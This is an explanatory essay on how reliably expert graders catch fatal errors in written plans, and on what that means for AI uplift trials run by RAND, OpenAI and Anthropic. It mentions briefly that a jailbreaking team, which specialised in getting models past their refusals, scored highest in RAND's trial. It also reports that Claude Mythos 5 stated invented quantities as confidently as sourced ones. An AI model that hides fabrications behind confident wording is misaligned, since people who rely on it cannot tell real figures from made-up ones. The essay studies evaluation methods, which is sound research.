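A study of data management plans is closer to specialists grading written plans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires grant applicants to explain how they will store and share their data. For *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues recruited 21 evaluators, more than half of them librarians or research support staff. Each evaluator read a sample plan published by the NIH, one written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one written by Meta's Llama 3.3, without being told who or what had written them. The evaluators rated their satisfaction and ticked the types of error they found in each part.

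| Author of the plan | Evaluators satisfied or very satisfied | Errors reported, all evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.5% | 48 |
| Human applicant | 42.9% | 147 |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.0% | 153 |

The same 21 evaluators produced both columns, so the last column can't confirm that they preferred GPT's plans because those plans had fewer mistakes. They may have reported few errors and high satisfaction because GPT's plans really were better, or because GPT's prose kept them from noticing errors. The study can't distinguish the two without a separate list of the errors in each plan.

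The error categories add to the problem because evaluators could report vague language, poor organization and bad grammar as errors, so the count partly measures fluency. Vagueness and missing content together made up about 43% of the errors they reported in the human plans. The evaluators also read the plans without the grant proposals behind them. GPT had received only the NIH's template, the name of the institute and a short description of the data, and it had to fill in the rest. An evaluator could tell that GPT had named a suitable archive, but not whether the project could use it.

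The evaluators may well have been right that GPT wrote better plans, since it was given the official template and such plans are largely meant to give clear, complete answers. Zeinali and colleagues still recommend expert review before anyone submits one. But an uplift study has the same problem if it asks graders for a score and a list of flaws, then uses the list to defend the score, because confident wording may have affected both. Hosking and colleagues could detect the effect of confident wording only because they had a second count of the errors to compare with the crowdworkers' count.

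### Whether paid specialists with a rubric would do the same

The graders in an uplift study know the subject, have a rubric and usually get more than three minutes. Each of these should reduce fluency bias, but the experiments only partly show by how much.

Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed listed errors more closely among people who had to check for those errors than among people who rated quality alone. This supports using rubrics, but the effect probably depends on how specific the rubric's items are. An item such as "is the milk below 45 °C when the culture goes in?" requires the grader to check one number, while "rate the accuracy of this stage from 0 to 10" can let a general impression affect the score. The crowdworkers who found extra factual errors in misplaced answers also had a list of separate criteria.

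Subject knowledge offers some protection, if only because specialists are better at spotting wrong numbers. But good editing still influenced the economists. They may have been easier to influence than technical graders would be, because the quality of an economics paper is partly a matter of taste, whereas a technical detail such as the temperature that kills a yoghurt culture is a matter of fact.

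Extra time helps less if the text is also longer. A grader with an hour for a twenty-page plan has three minutes a page, and the experts in Amazon's trial had about forty readings each. But an hour lets a grader go back to a doubtful step, which a judge with a three-minute limit can't do.

Graders may also have learned to distrust polish, since by 2026 any specialist has seen plenty of fluent but mistaken AI text. But this helps only if they can tell which plans to distrust, and just 3 of the 21 evaluators of data management plans recognised GPT's as AI-written. Kabir's programmers did much better, but they compared two answers side by side and knew that one came from ChatGPT.

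The economists' results suggest roughly how large the direct effect on scores might be. Editing raised their ratings by 0.4 points, less than half of the one-point difference that Amazon's team required between arms. If a third of any improvement in writing carries over into the score, the AI arm's plans would have to be about three points better written than the control arm's to produce a full point of false uplift. A novice's notes and a model's prose could differ that much, but it would be a large average difference across a whole arm, particularly when graders are told not to mark down bare bullet points. On these numbers, a preference for good writing would add to measured uplift but would seldom produce it alone. A grader who misses a fatal error because the wording is confident makes a much bigger mistake, of perhaps seven points on a single plan. The size of that effect depends on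 how many such errors specialists catch in the first place.

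## How often experts find fatal errors in technical text

A grader who isn't swayed by good prose can still pass a plan that would fail. For example, the yoghurt instructions that rest the hot milk for only ten minutes could be written as two polished pages or as misspelled notes. A grader who never works out how fast a covered pot cools might give both versions 7 out of 10. The fluency bias is zero because the scores are equal, but both are far too high. Rewriting every plan in the same plain style before grading would not help this grader, who would still need to calculate how fast the milk cools.

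Researchers measure missed errors by giving readers text with known errors, usually ones the researchers planted, and counting how many the readers find. This differs from experiments that change the wording.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a grader finds:

detection rate = errors found / errors present

Graders can inflate their detection rate by marking every step as an error. Someone who writes "this will fail" beside every line of the yoghurt plan has a detection rate of 100%, because they have marked the ten-minute rest, which is the real error. But they have also marked heating the milk and adding live culture, which are both correct. A correct step that a grader marks as an error is called a false alarm.

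Even rare false alarms add up over a long plan. Suppose a workable plan has 40 steps and a grader has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The plan's chance of passing is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the grader rejects more than half of such plans. The same grader will also reject many flawed plans for the wrong reason and appear vigilant. A study that uses only flawed plans can't detect this problem. It also needs workable plans to measure the true pass rate, the share of workable plans that graders judge workable.

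False alarms are common. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online checklist to look for missing information in reports of clinical trials. They judged an average of 6.39 topics per manuscript correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers, and they caught most of the real gaps. But they also flagged as inadequately reported 372 topics that the reference assessors had considered adequate. When the assessors looked again, they agreed with the junior researchers on only eight of them.

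### Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol

The closest thing to a measured detection rate for written procedures comes from tests that developers use on AI models, some of which people have also taken. One of them is BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it uses protocols covering 11 common laboratory techniques, and the reader has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring changes that make no difference. Because of these harmless changes, readers can't succeed by reporting whatever looks unusual. In the yeast plan, using brown sugar instead of white would be a harmless change, while boiling the jar after adding the yeast would be the mistake.

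Human experts scored 38.4% on BioLP-bench, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Ivanov has said he used graduate students as the experts because he could not afford scientists with doctorates.

Scientists with doctorates did much better on ProtocolQA, a similar test, where they scored 79%. ProtocolQA is part of *LAB-Bench* (2024), a set of biology questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. In each question, the reader sees a protocol with an error in it, a description of the disappointing result and a list of possible fixes. If the protocol were for yoghurt, the reader might learn that the milk stayed liquid overnight and have to choose between using fresher milk, stirring for longer and letting the pot cool to 45 °C before adding the culture. Someone who would not have noticed the error unprompted could still pick the right fix from that list.

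For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the list of possible answers from 108 ProtocolQA questions and gave them as short-answer questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, which is a better guide to what one grader would find alone than the group's consensus score of 54%.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop from 79% to 42%. If each question had four options and readers guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, a score of 79% would mean they knew the answer to 72% of the questions. The options also let readers rule out implausible answers, as FutureHouse warns, and the remaining ones show which steps to check. The short-answer version is also stricter than grading in one respect, because readers have to propose a repair. A scientist who noticed that the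 milk was too hot but suggested the wrong remedy would get no credit, even though a grader who noticed the same problem would fail the plan.

| Test | Readers | Form of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | PhD-level scientists | Choice from a list | 79% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 19 scientists with doctorates | Written | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| BioLP-bench | Graduate students | Written | 38% |
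| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with doctorates | Written | 36% (80th percentile) |

Expertise seems to matter less than whether answers are written or multiple-choice. The median scientist with a doctorate beat Ivanov's graduate students by only four points when both had to write their answers, though on different questions. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from 52 protocols that are not available online, was harder still. Specialists wrote down procedures they had used, introduced subtle mistakes that people make in the lab, and described how the experiment failed. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, compared with 63% for experts on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific.

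OpenAI's GPT-4o took both of the older tests, scoring 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench. Its expertise was the same each time, so most of the gap between the human scores probably comes from differences between the tests. The time people spent may also have contributed. FutureHouse let people use any tool except AI chatbots, which helps only those who have time to look things up, and it is unclear whether the two groups worked for equally long.

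None of these scores carries over directly to the graders in an uplift study. Everyone who took the tests knew that something was wrong, and in three of the four they also knew how the experiment had turned out. A grader knows neither, and may read forty plans. Test writers can also plant only errors they know about. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) raises the concern that, in two newer tests, the changes experts think of may differ from those people make in real laboratory work. But graders may have hours for a plan, and a rubric that lists likely failures would point them to the right steps. About 40% seems a reasonable guess for how often a grader without such a list would find a fatal error, though that may be too high for subtle errors. AI models have since overtaken people on tests like these. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that its GPT-5.5 had beaten every human expert's score on one evaluator's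 fixed biology questions.

### Journal reviewers and planted flaws

Journal reviewers work more like graders, because they have to give an overall verdict on a long text without being told whether it contains a mistake. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

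The trial was designed to test blinding. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper and others didn't, and some had to sign their reports. Group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses found, and the differences weren't significant. Blinded reviewers were, if anything, less likely to recommend rejection. This result suggests that blinding won't help graders in uplift studies find errors, though there are other good reasons to blind them.

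Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed a trial of reviewer training in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. In the trial, 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, received one of two kinds of training or none. They were given three papers with nine major and five minor errors planted in them, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to about 3 of the major errors, depending on the paper.

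The training was either a workshop with editors or a self-study package. Afterwards, trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine major errors (36%) and untrained ones found 2.7 (30%), according to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). ASAPbio, a group that promotes openness in scientific publishing, notes that the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. They may have recognised bad papers more often or just become harsher, but it is impossible to tell which, because every paper in the trial was flawed.

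Lack of time doesn't fully explain the misses. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in the BMJ trial spent 117 minutes on a manuscript with training and 109 without. They still missed about two thirds of the major errors, despite spending far longer than the few minutes judges had in most of the fluency experiments. Experience may not help much either. A 2007 study by Callaham and Tercier, summarised in *Peer Review*, found no type of formal training or experience that predicted how well a reviewer performed.

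Reviewers do about as badly with natural errors as with planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. Reviewers do notice more errors than they report, since someone who has found two good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to list six more. Many weaknesses in a medical paper are also matters of degree, whereas yeast at 60 °C is dead. I expect specialists to do better on a clear technical fact than on a debatable choice of statistics, but the protocol tests suggest that they still miss a lot.

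### Errors outside a grader's specialty

A model can seem most helpful where its user can't see the errors, as one tester of Claude Mythos Preview warned. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets one in five statements wrong in every field, and that a user recognises 80% of the wrong statements in their own field but only 20% in other fields. The user will notice errors in 16% of the statements about their own field and 4% of the others, so the model will seem to make a quarter as many errors outside their specialty even though its error rate is the same.

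A grader faces the same problem in any plan that spans several fields. The ten-minute rest is a small example. A microbiologist knows that very hot milk kills the culture but may not know how slowly two litres cool under a lid. A heating engineer could estimate that the milk is still well above 70 °C but may not know that this would kill the bacteria. Both could pass the plan, each assuming that the part they couldn't judge was routine for someone in another field. A second microbiologist on the panel would make little difference.

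Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, which took 469 hours. They included a paper only if one of the scientists worked in its subfield, so that the judge would know the methods. Limited knowledge of a subfield's customs was one of the three main causes of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms, so unfamiliarity produces false alarms as well as missed errors.

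Kim and colleagues also found that a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had made about the same paper. If every valid point were equally easy to see and reviewers worked independently, the second reviewer would raise the same share of the first one's points as of all valid points, so 25.8% would be an estimate of the detection rate. That is close to the quarter that Godlee's reviewers found. These assumptions are rough, since many criticisms are matters of taste and editors often choose reviewers for different specialties. But the estimate fits the other evidence that a single expert sees only a fraction of what is wrong with a text.

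### From missed errors to passed plans

A grader who misses most errors can still reach the right verdict, because finding one fatal error is enough to fail a plan. Godlee's reviewers missed six of eight weaknesses on average, but the two they found could have been enough for a rejection. The important measure for an uplift study is the false pass rate, the share of fatally flawed plans that graders judge workable.

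Suppose a plan has *k* fatal errors. A grader finds each one with probability *d*, independently of the others, and fails the plan on finding any of them. The chance of missing a particular error is 1 − *d*. The plan passes only if the grader misses all *k*, so the chances multiply:

false pass rate = (1 − *d*)ᵏ

If *d* is 38%, the BioLP-bench score, the grader misses a single error 62% of the time and, when there are four errors, misses all four 15% of the time (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15).

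| Detection rate | One fatal error | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Godlee's reviewers) | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 38% (BioLP-bench) | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 79% (ProtocolQA with a list of answers) | 21% | 4% | 0.2% |

Missed errors matter most when a plan is nearly workable. A grader who misses one fatal error in a plan with many can still reject it because of the others, but a grader who misses the only fatal error may conclude that the plan would work.

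Plans written with recent models contain few enough fatal errors that a grader could miss all of them. In the Mythos Preview trial, whose rubric listed 18 fatal failures, plans that people wrote with the model contained 4.3 of them on average, and the best had two. Anthropic reports an average of 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A grader who finds each fatal error 38% of the time would pass 4% of plans with seven such errors, 15% of those with four and 38% of those with two, although none of these plans would work. Anthropic's graders had the list of failures and presumably found far more than 38%. But graders who work from general impressions would become less reliable as models improve, even if their skill stayed the same. This could raise or lower measured uplift, depending on which arm of the trial wrote the nearly workable plans.

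The formula also implies that most of the plans a grader approves could fail. Suppose 10 plans out of 100 work, the other 90 have one fatal error each, and the grader passes every plan in which they find no error. The grader would pass the 10 good plans and about 56 bad ones, so 85% of the approved plans would fail. If the 90 bad plans had four fatal errors each, the grader would pass about 13 of them, and 57% of the approved plans would fail.

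In practice, finding one fatal error doesn't always fail a plan. Some graders forgive an error that they expect the writer to fix, and averaging scores across several graders, as Amazon did, lets a flawed plan keep a middling score after one grader has found the error. Both raise the false pass rate above the formula's value. False alarms lower it, because graders sometimes fail a bad plan over a step that was fine.

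### Graders who differ, and errors that are hard for everyone

Independence is the formula's weakest assumption, and data from the BMJ trial can be used to check it. On one paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The standard deviation would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others. The wider spread means that some reviewers found many errors and others almost none, perhaps because they differed in skill or in how carefully they read.

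Differences in how many errors graders find make plans with several errors more likely to pass. If every grader finds 38% of errors, a plan with one error passes 62% of the time and a plan with four passes 15% of the time. If half the graders find 70% of errors and the other half find 6%, the average is still 38%, and a plan with one error still passes 62% of the time. But a plan with four errors now passes 39% of the time, because the graders who find only 6% of errors pass 78% of such plans.

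Some errors are also hard for everyone to find, which limits the usual remedy of adding more graders. If three graders each have an independent 38% chance of finding an error, all three miss it only 24% of the time. But if all graders find the same 38% of errors and miss the rest, a plan with one error would pass 62% of the time whether one person read it or thirty, and the thirty would agree perfectly.

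The truth is presumably between these extremes. The short-answer ProtocolQA scores are some evidence that experts often struggle with the same questions. If each scientist had had the same 42% chance of answering each question correctly, and their wrong answers had varied, the most common answer in a group of 19 would nearly always have been right. The consensus score was only 54%, so there were probably some questions that most of the group got wrong. This inference depends on how many scientists answered each question and how OpenAI combined their answers.

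Errors that are hard to find are also the most likely to remain in a finished plan, because writers fix the ones they notice. Suppose a draft has four fatal errors, which a typical grader would find with probabilities of 80%, 40%, 20% and 12%. The average is again 38%, and the grader misses all four, and passes the draft, 8% of the time. The writer rereads it, perhaps asks a model to check it, and removes the two most visible errors. The plan still can't work, but the grader now passes it 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time. If the writer then removes the third error, the grader passes the plan 88% of the time, compared with the 62% implied by the average detection rate.

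## How published uplift trials have graded plans with hidden errors

Whether a missed error distorts a trial depends partly on what the graders have to record. An expert who misses the ten-minute rest when reading the yoghurt plan may still catch it if they have to record how hot the milk is when the culture goes in, but not having to do more than rate the plan's chance of success gives them no such prompt. Graders in published trials have had to give anything from one overall score to a verdict on each of 18 named failures.

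### One score for the whole plan

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran one of the first such trials at RAND, an American research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams played attackers and each wrote a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Twelve teams took part, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research report. Each team had up to seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the work. Experts then rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point viability scale.

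According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Overall, teams with either model scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64), which means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

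A scale like this relies entirely on the grader to spot errors. An expert grading the polished yoghurt plan might rate its viability 2 after working out the temperature, or 7 without doing so. If the 12 teams were split evenly among the three conditions, each average came from four plans, and one plan rated 7 instead of 2 would raise its average by 1.25 points, more than twice the larger of the two reported differences. Even without such mistakes, the result is imprecise. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from about 1.2 points in favour of the internet-only teams to 0.8 points in favour of the teams with a model.

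Teams with a model did not score higher than teams without one. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts always give AI-assisted plans a large bonus for good writing, since such a bonus should have raised those teams' scores unless the model also made their plans worse. But teams with seven weeks can polish their own prose, so the plans may not have differed much in fluency. The highest score in the study went to a team that specialised in jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its refusals. The score alone doesn't show whether that team had the best plan or the most convincing one.

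### Separate scores for accuracy and completeness

OpenAI divided the work into five tasks, which took its 100 participants an average of 20 to 30 minutes each. An expert from Gryphon Scientific with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience scored the answers. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them again. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer included all the key steps. Completeness, on the same scale, measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out.

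Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. GPT-4 is now many generations old, so this trial and the RAND one are useful mainly for what they show about grading.

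The faulty yoghurt plan's equipment list, timetable and troubleshooting section would raise its completeness score, and the ten-minute rest would barely lower it. On accuracy, a grader who was ticking off steps might see that the plan rests the milk before adding the culture and count that step as present. A grader who noticed the error would deduct points, but the number would depend on where the error came, because missing a step also forfeited the later steps in that part of the rubric. In a part with ten equal steps, a fatal error in step two would leave one point, while a fatal error in step ten would leave nine. Both plans would fail, and OpenAI acknowledged that, in principle, only a full 10 meant success. But it treated any accuracy score of 8 or more as a cause for concern, so only the second plan would count as dangerous.

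If GPT-4 had only made answers longer, completeness should have risen but not accuracy. The students' results partly fit this, since their completeness rose more than their accuracy, but the biologists' accuracy rose slightly more than their completeness. With about 25 people in each group, neither pattern is reliable. The biologists also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

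A result from June 2026 is clearer evidence that rubrics can reward length. On an automated test of long written answers, which involved no human participants, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.82. The newer model's answers were typically shorter and often skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic concluded that the model had not really become less capable. That judgment is reasonable, but it also implies that a longer answer can score higher without being better.

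### Counting critical failures

In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people had up to two days to write a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte then graded. People with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic reported critical failures as well as scores, and a plan can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a yoghurt rubric has 96 points, four of them for the cooling step. The plan with the ten-minute rest could earn the other 92 points, or 96%, and still fail to make yoghurt.

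A critical-failure gate deals with this problem. It is a rubric item that specifies in advance a failure that would defeat the plan by itself. A plan that fails any one gate fails overall, however many points it earns elsewhere.

The fullest published use of gates is in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates, none specialists in weapons or defence, each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. They could spread the hours over three days, or four in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. Scientists had already published the procedure, so the rubric's writers could work from a method that succeeds. The rubric had 96 points and 18 gates.

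Anthropic shows the internet-only group's average number of failures only in a chart. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page about the model, puts it at 11.6. That figure is probably approximate, because the same page gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic gives 6.6.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with only the internet | 6 | About 11.6 |
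| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. The trial could count as a notable result only if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, a tenth of the number of gates.

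The protocols look better when scored by points than when checked for critical failures. *Section 2*, an online summary of the same chart, reports that the internet-only group earned 27% of the points on average, and Mythos Preview working alone earned 68%. Mythos Preview's protocols contained an average of four failures each, any one of which would have ruined the procedure, but a reader who saw only the 68% might think they would mostly work.

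Comparisons between the models are less reliable than the comparison with the internet-only group. People with Opus 4.6 had more failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, which may reflect the extra day in the earlier trial or which ten people took part. If these factors can shift an average by a whole failure, the drop from 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is only moderate evidence that Mythos Preview helped more. Anthropic describes only the difference between Mythos Preview and the internet-only group as significant.

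All of these protocols would fail if someone followed them exactly as written, so the number of failures measures how far they were from working. How much that number matters depends on how well the person using the protocol can repair the failures. For someone with an 80% chance of repairing each one, cutting the failures from twelve to four raises the chance of eventual success from 7% to 41%.

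### Whether fluency could explain the lower count

By the graders' count, people with Mythos Preview had about seven fewer critical failures per protocol than people with only the internet. Graders can count only the failures that they notice, so, if false alarms are rare,

failures counted = failures present × detection rate

Suppose both groups really made the same number of critical failures, but graders missed more of them in the smoother, AI-assisted text. The graders' detection rate for the AI-assisted protocols would then have to be 37% (4.3/11.6) of their rate for the internet-only protocols. If they found 90% of the failures in the internet-only protocols, they would have found only 33% in the AI-assisted ones.

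That would be a very large effect of style. In Park and colleagues' experiment, online workers reported only about a fifth fewer errors when the tone was confident than when it was hedged. Hosking and colleagues found a larger gap among crowdworkers, though not for the same set of errors. Specialists looking for 18 named failures should be harder to distract than either group. The protocols that people wrote with Mythos Preview therefore very probably did contain fewer of the listed failures.

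Some of the gap may still come from how much each group managed to write down. A protocol fails the gate for a vital step whether it omits the step or gets it wrong. Someone with a browser and 16 hours may run out of time before reaching the last stages, whereas a model can draft all of them in minutes. OpenAI had a similar worry about GPT-4. Writing faster is real help, but if the internet-only group could have filled the gaps with another week's work, the model saved a week of work rather than providing a new ability. Anthropic doesn't report how many failures were missing steps and how many were wrong ones.

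The last row of the table also contains a hint about how well people catch a model's errors. Protocols by Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 failures, and those by biologists working with it averaged 4.3, even though the biologists had two working days to find and fix the model's mistakes. One would expect this result if trained readers missed most of a model's critical errors. It isn't proof, because the model produced only five protocols alone, and Anthropic had given it additional tools for those. The biologists may also have fixed some of the model's errors and added some of their own.

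### What a list of failures leaves out

Whether a gate catches a hidden error depends on its wording. A plan with the ten-minute rest would pass the gate "The plan cools the milk before adding the culture", because it does cool the milk, just not by enough. It would fail "The milk is below 45 °C when the culture goes in", provided the grader works out the temperature. Fluent writing is most likely to get past gates of the first kind, which check only that a step is present, because a model trained on many recipes will include every step that a recipe normally has. Anthropic has not published the wording of its 18 gates, presumably because doing so would help an attacker, so outsiders can't judge which kind they are.

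A grader may not be able to check a number just by reading the plan. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 told Anthropic that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from nearby values or invented them. The only way to tell was to recalculate them independently. A grader who must apply a gate about a quantity but has no time to recalculate it has to trust either the text or their own memory.

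Other failures are not on the list because people who write gates think of the ways the usual method goes wrong, and a plan may not follow that method. Mythos Preview tended to over-complicate its designs, and every unusual part can fail in its own ways. If a yoghurt plan replaces the towel with a home-made electric heater, no gate based on an ordinary recipe will cover whether the heater switches itself off before it cooks the bacteria. Fixed criteria can also be too strict. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that the scoring in one of its automated design tests may reject approaches that would work and pass some that would not.

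Unlisted failures probably don't reverse the result for Mythos Preview. To cancel a lead of seven listed failures, the AI-assisted protocols would need seven more unlisted ones than the internet-only protocols, and a list of 18 would have to be very poor to miss so many. But unlisted failures become more important as plans improve. If each of the 18 gates had the same chance of catching a failure, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of protocols would pass every gate at an average of 4.3 failures. At 1.8, the average below which Anthropic would consider the result notable, 15% would pass them all (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). Graders using only the gates would call those protocols workable, even if they contained fatal errors that weren't on the list.

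Anthropic has since relied more on open-ended exercises. Its reports on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 include no new trial that counts failures against gates.

### Open-ended plans and outside experts

If a plan's author is free to choose the whole approach, nobody can list the plan's possible failures in advance. In a second trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore had several outside experts judge each of the ten plans independently. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the experts had found even one credible plan that the model had substantially improved. They found none, and even the best plans had technical gaps.

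These graders clearly were not swayed by good prose. However, everyone in the trial had the model, so the graders presumably knew that all the plans were AI-assisted and may have been more suspicious than blinded graders would be. Because the trial had no control arm, it also can't show whether plans written without a model would have fared better or worse. The graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed, which meant guessing what a stranger could have done without it.

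Grades seem to depend considerably on who does the grading. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams write plans. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. All five plans had critical gaps when examined closely. In a separate exercise, expert testers wrote plans with the same model and judged their own plans largely feasible. An author who overlooks an error while writing a plan will probably overlook it again while grading it, though the experts also knew more, so their plans may well have been better.

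Anthropic also ran a small chemistry trial of Mythos 5, with seven chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet. Outside specialists graded the results, and Anthropic reports significant uplift. With only three people in the control group, grading one of their plans 8 when it deserved 2 would raise that group's average by two points. The specialists found the AI-assisted plans plausible on paper but dependent on untested physics.

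### When graders cannot tell specialists from generalists

The most puzzling grading result comes from a harmless exercise in which teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired an expert in using language models with a biologist, and only some of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. When the teams used Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might replace scarce expertise.

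With Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but Anthropic reports that the graders "could not reliably distinguish" the specialists' submissions from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the model had largely closed the expertise gap between generalists and specialists, though specialists were still slightly better at spotting technical details.

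The graders would give similar scores if the gap between specialists and generalists remained but the graders could not see it. Suppose a specialist's plan has one hidden error, a generalist's has three, and a grader has a 20% chance of finding each error. The grader would find nothing wrong in 80% of the specialists' plans and 51% of the generalists' plans (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With only two plans from one group and three from the other, the grader could easily see no difference between the groups.

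The plant specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had not flagged, which gives this possibility some support. If generalist teams accepted similar designs without noticing the trade-off, their plans contained the sort of error that only an expert would catch. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened, or whether the graders marked any team down for it.

Frontier Design Group's explanation may still be right. Models know the published literature well, and a generalist with a good model and a skilled user of it could plausibly do much of what a specialist does. To find out, the organisers would also have needed teams without a model. If graders could tell specialists from generalists among those teams but not among the teams with a model, either the model had narrowed the real difference or its prose had hidden it. If graders couldn't tell them apart in the group without a model either,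 the scores would be a poor measure of expertise.

Later graders have been much harsher about feasibility, giving no score above 3 out of 10 up to and including the reports written with Claude Mythos 5.2. Yet in the results that Mowshowitz quotes, they also estimated that reproducing those reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. They evidently recognised how much work a report contained without believing that it would succeed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an impressive document raises every score. The low scores mean that polish was not enough to make these plans seem workable, but they don't show that the graders found all the errors, since a plan that gets 3 may deserve 0.

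### A few graders with unknown detection rates

With only a few graders, one person's oversight can change the result. Two of the three chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help 3 out of 4, and the third rated it 0. If one of the two had also given it a 0, the median would have dropped from 3 to 0.

In September 2026, outside reviewers criticized Anthropic for relying on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold concerning new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. They asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and let independent assessors check its main claims against the unpublished data. They also warned that evaluations that take experts a long time may become impractical as models improve faster.

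More experts would make the averages steadier but would help much less with errors that nearly every expert overlooks. Independent assessors who read the same plans in the same way would have the same weakness. The reviewers did not ask Anthropic to measure how many errors its graders find.

None of the trial reports from RAND, OpenAI or Anthropic gives how often graders detected hidden errors. OpenAI describes its graders' qualifications and says they were blinded, but does not report how often the second expert changed the first one's scores. Anthropic does not say who graded the Mythos Preview protocols or whether the graders knew which group had written each one.

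Graders in some of these trials found problems in every plan, but they could have done so even if each of them missed most of the errors. Suppose that each of ten plans has four fatal errors, and that two graders read every plan, each with an independent 38% chance of finding any given error. They would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error in a given plan, and would reject all ten plans about 80% of the time. If each plan had only one fatal error, the same graders would have about a 62% chance of finding it, and would reject all ten plans less than 1% of the time.

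## What happens when plans judged on paper are carried out

Carrying out a plan is the strongest check on how it was graded, because an error takes effect whether or not anyone noticed it. Milk that rests for only ten minutes after heating kills the yoghurt culture, even if every expert approved the plan. Carrying out a plan also exposes errors that no rubric listed. While researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were preparing the pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers could see the error by looking at the equipment, which a grader would have to know already to catch it.

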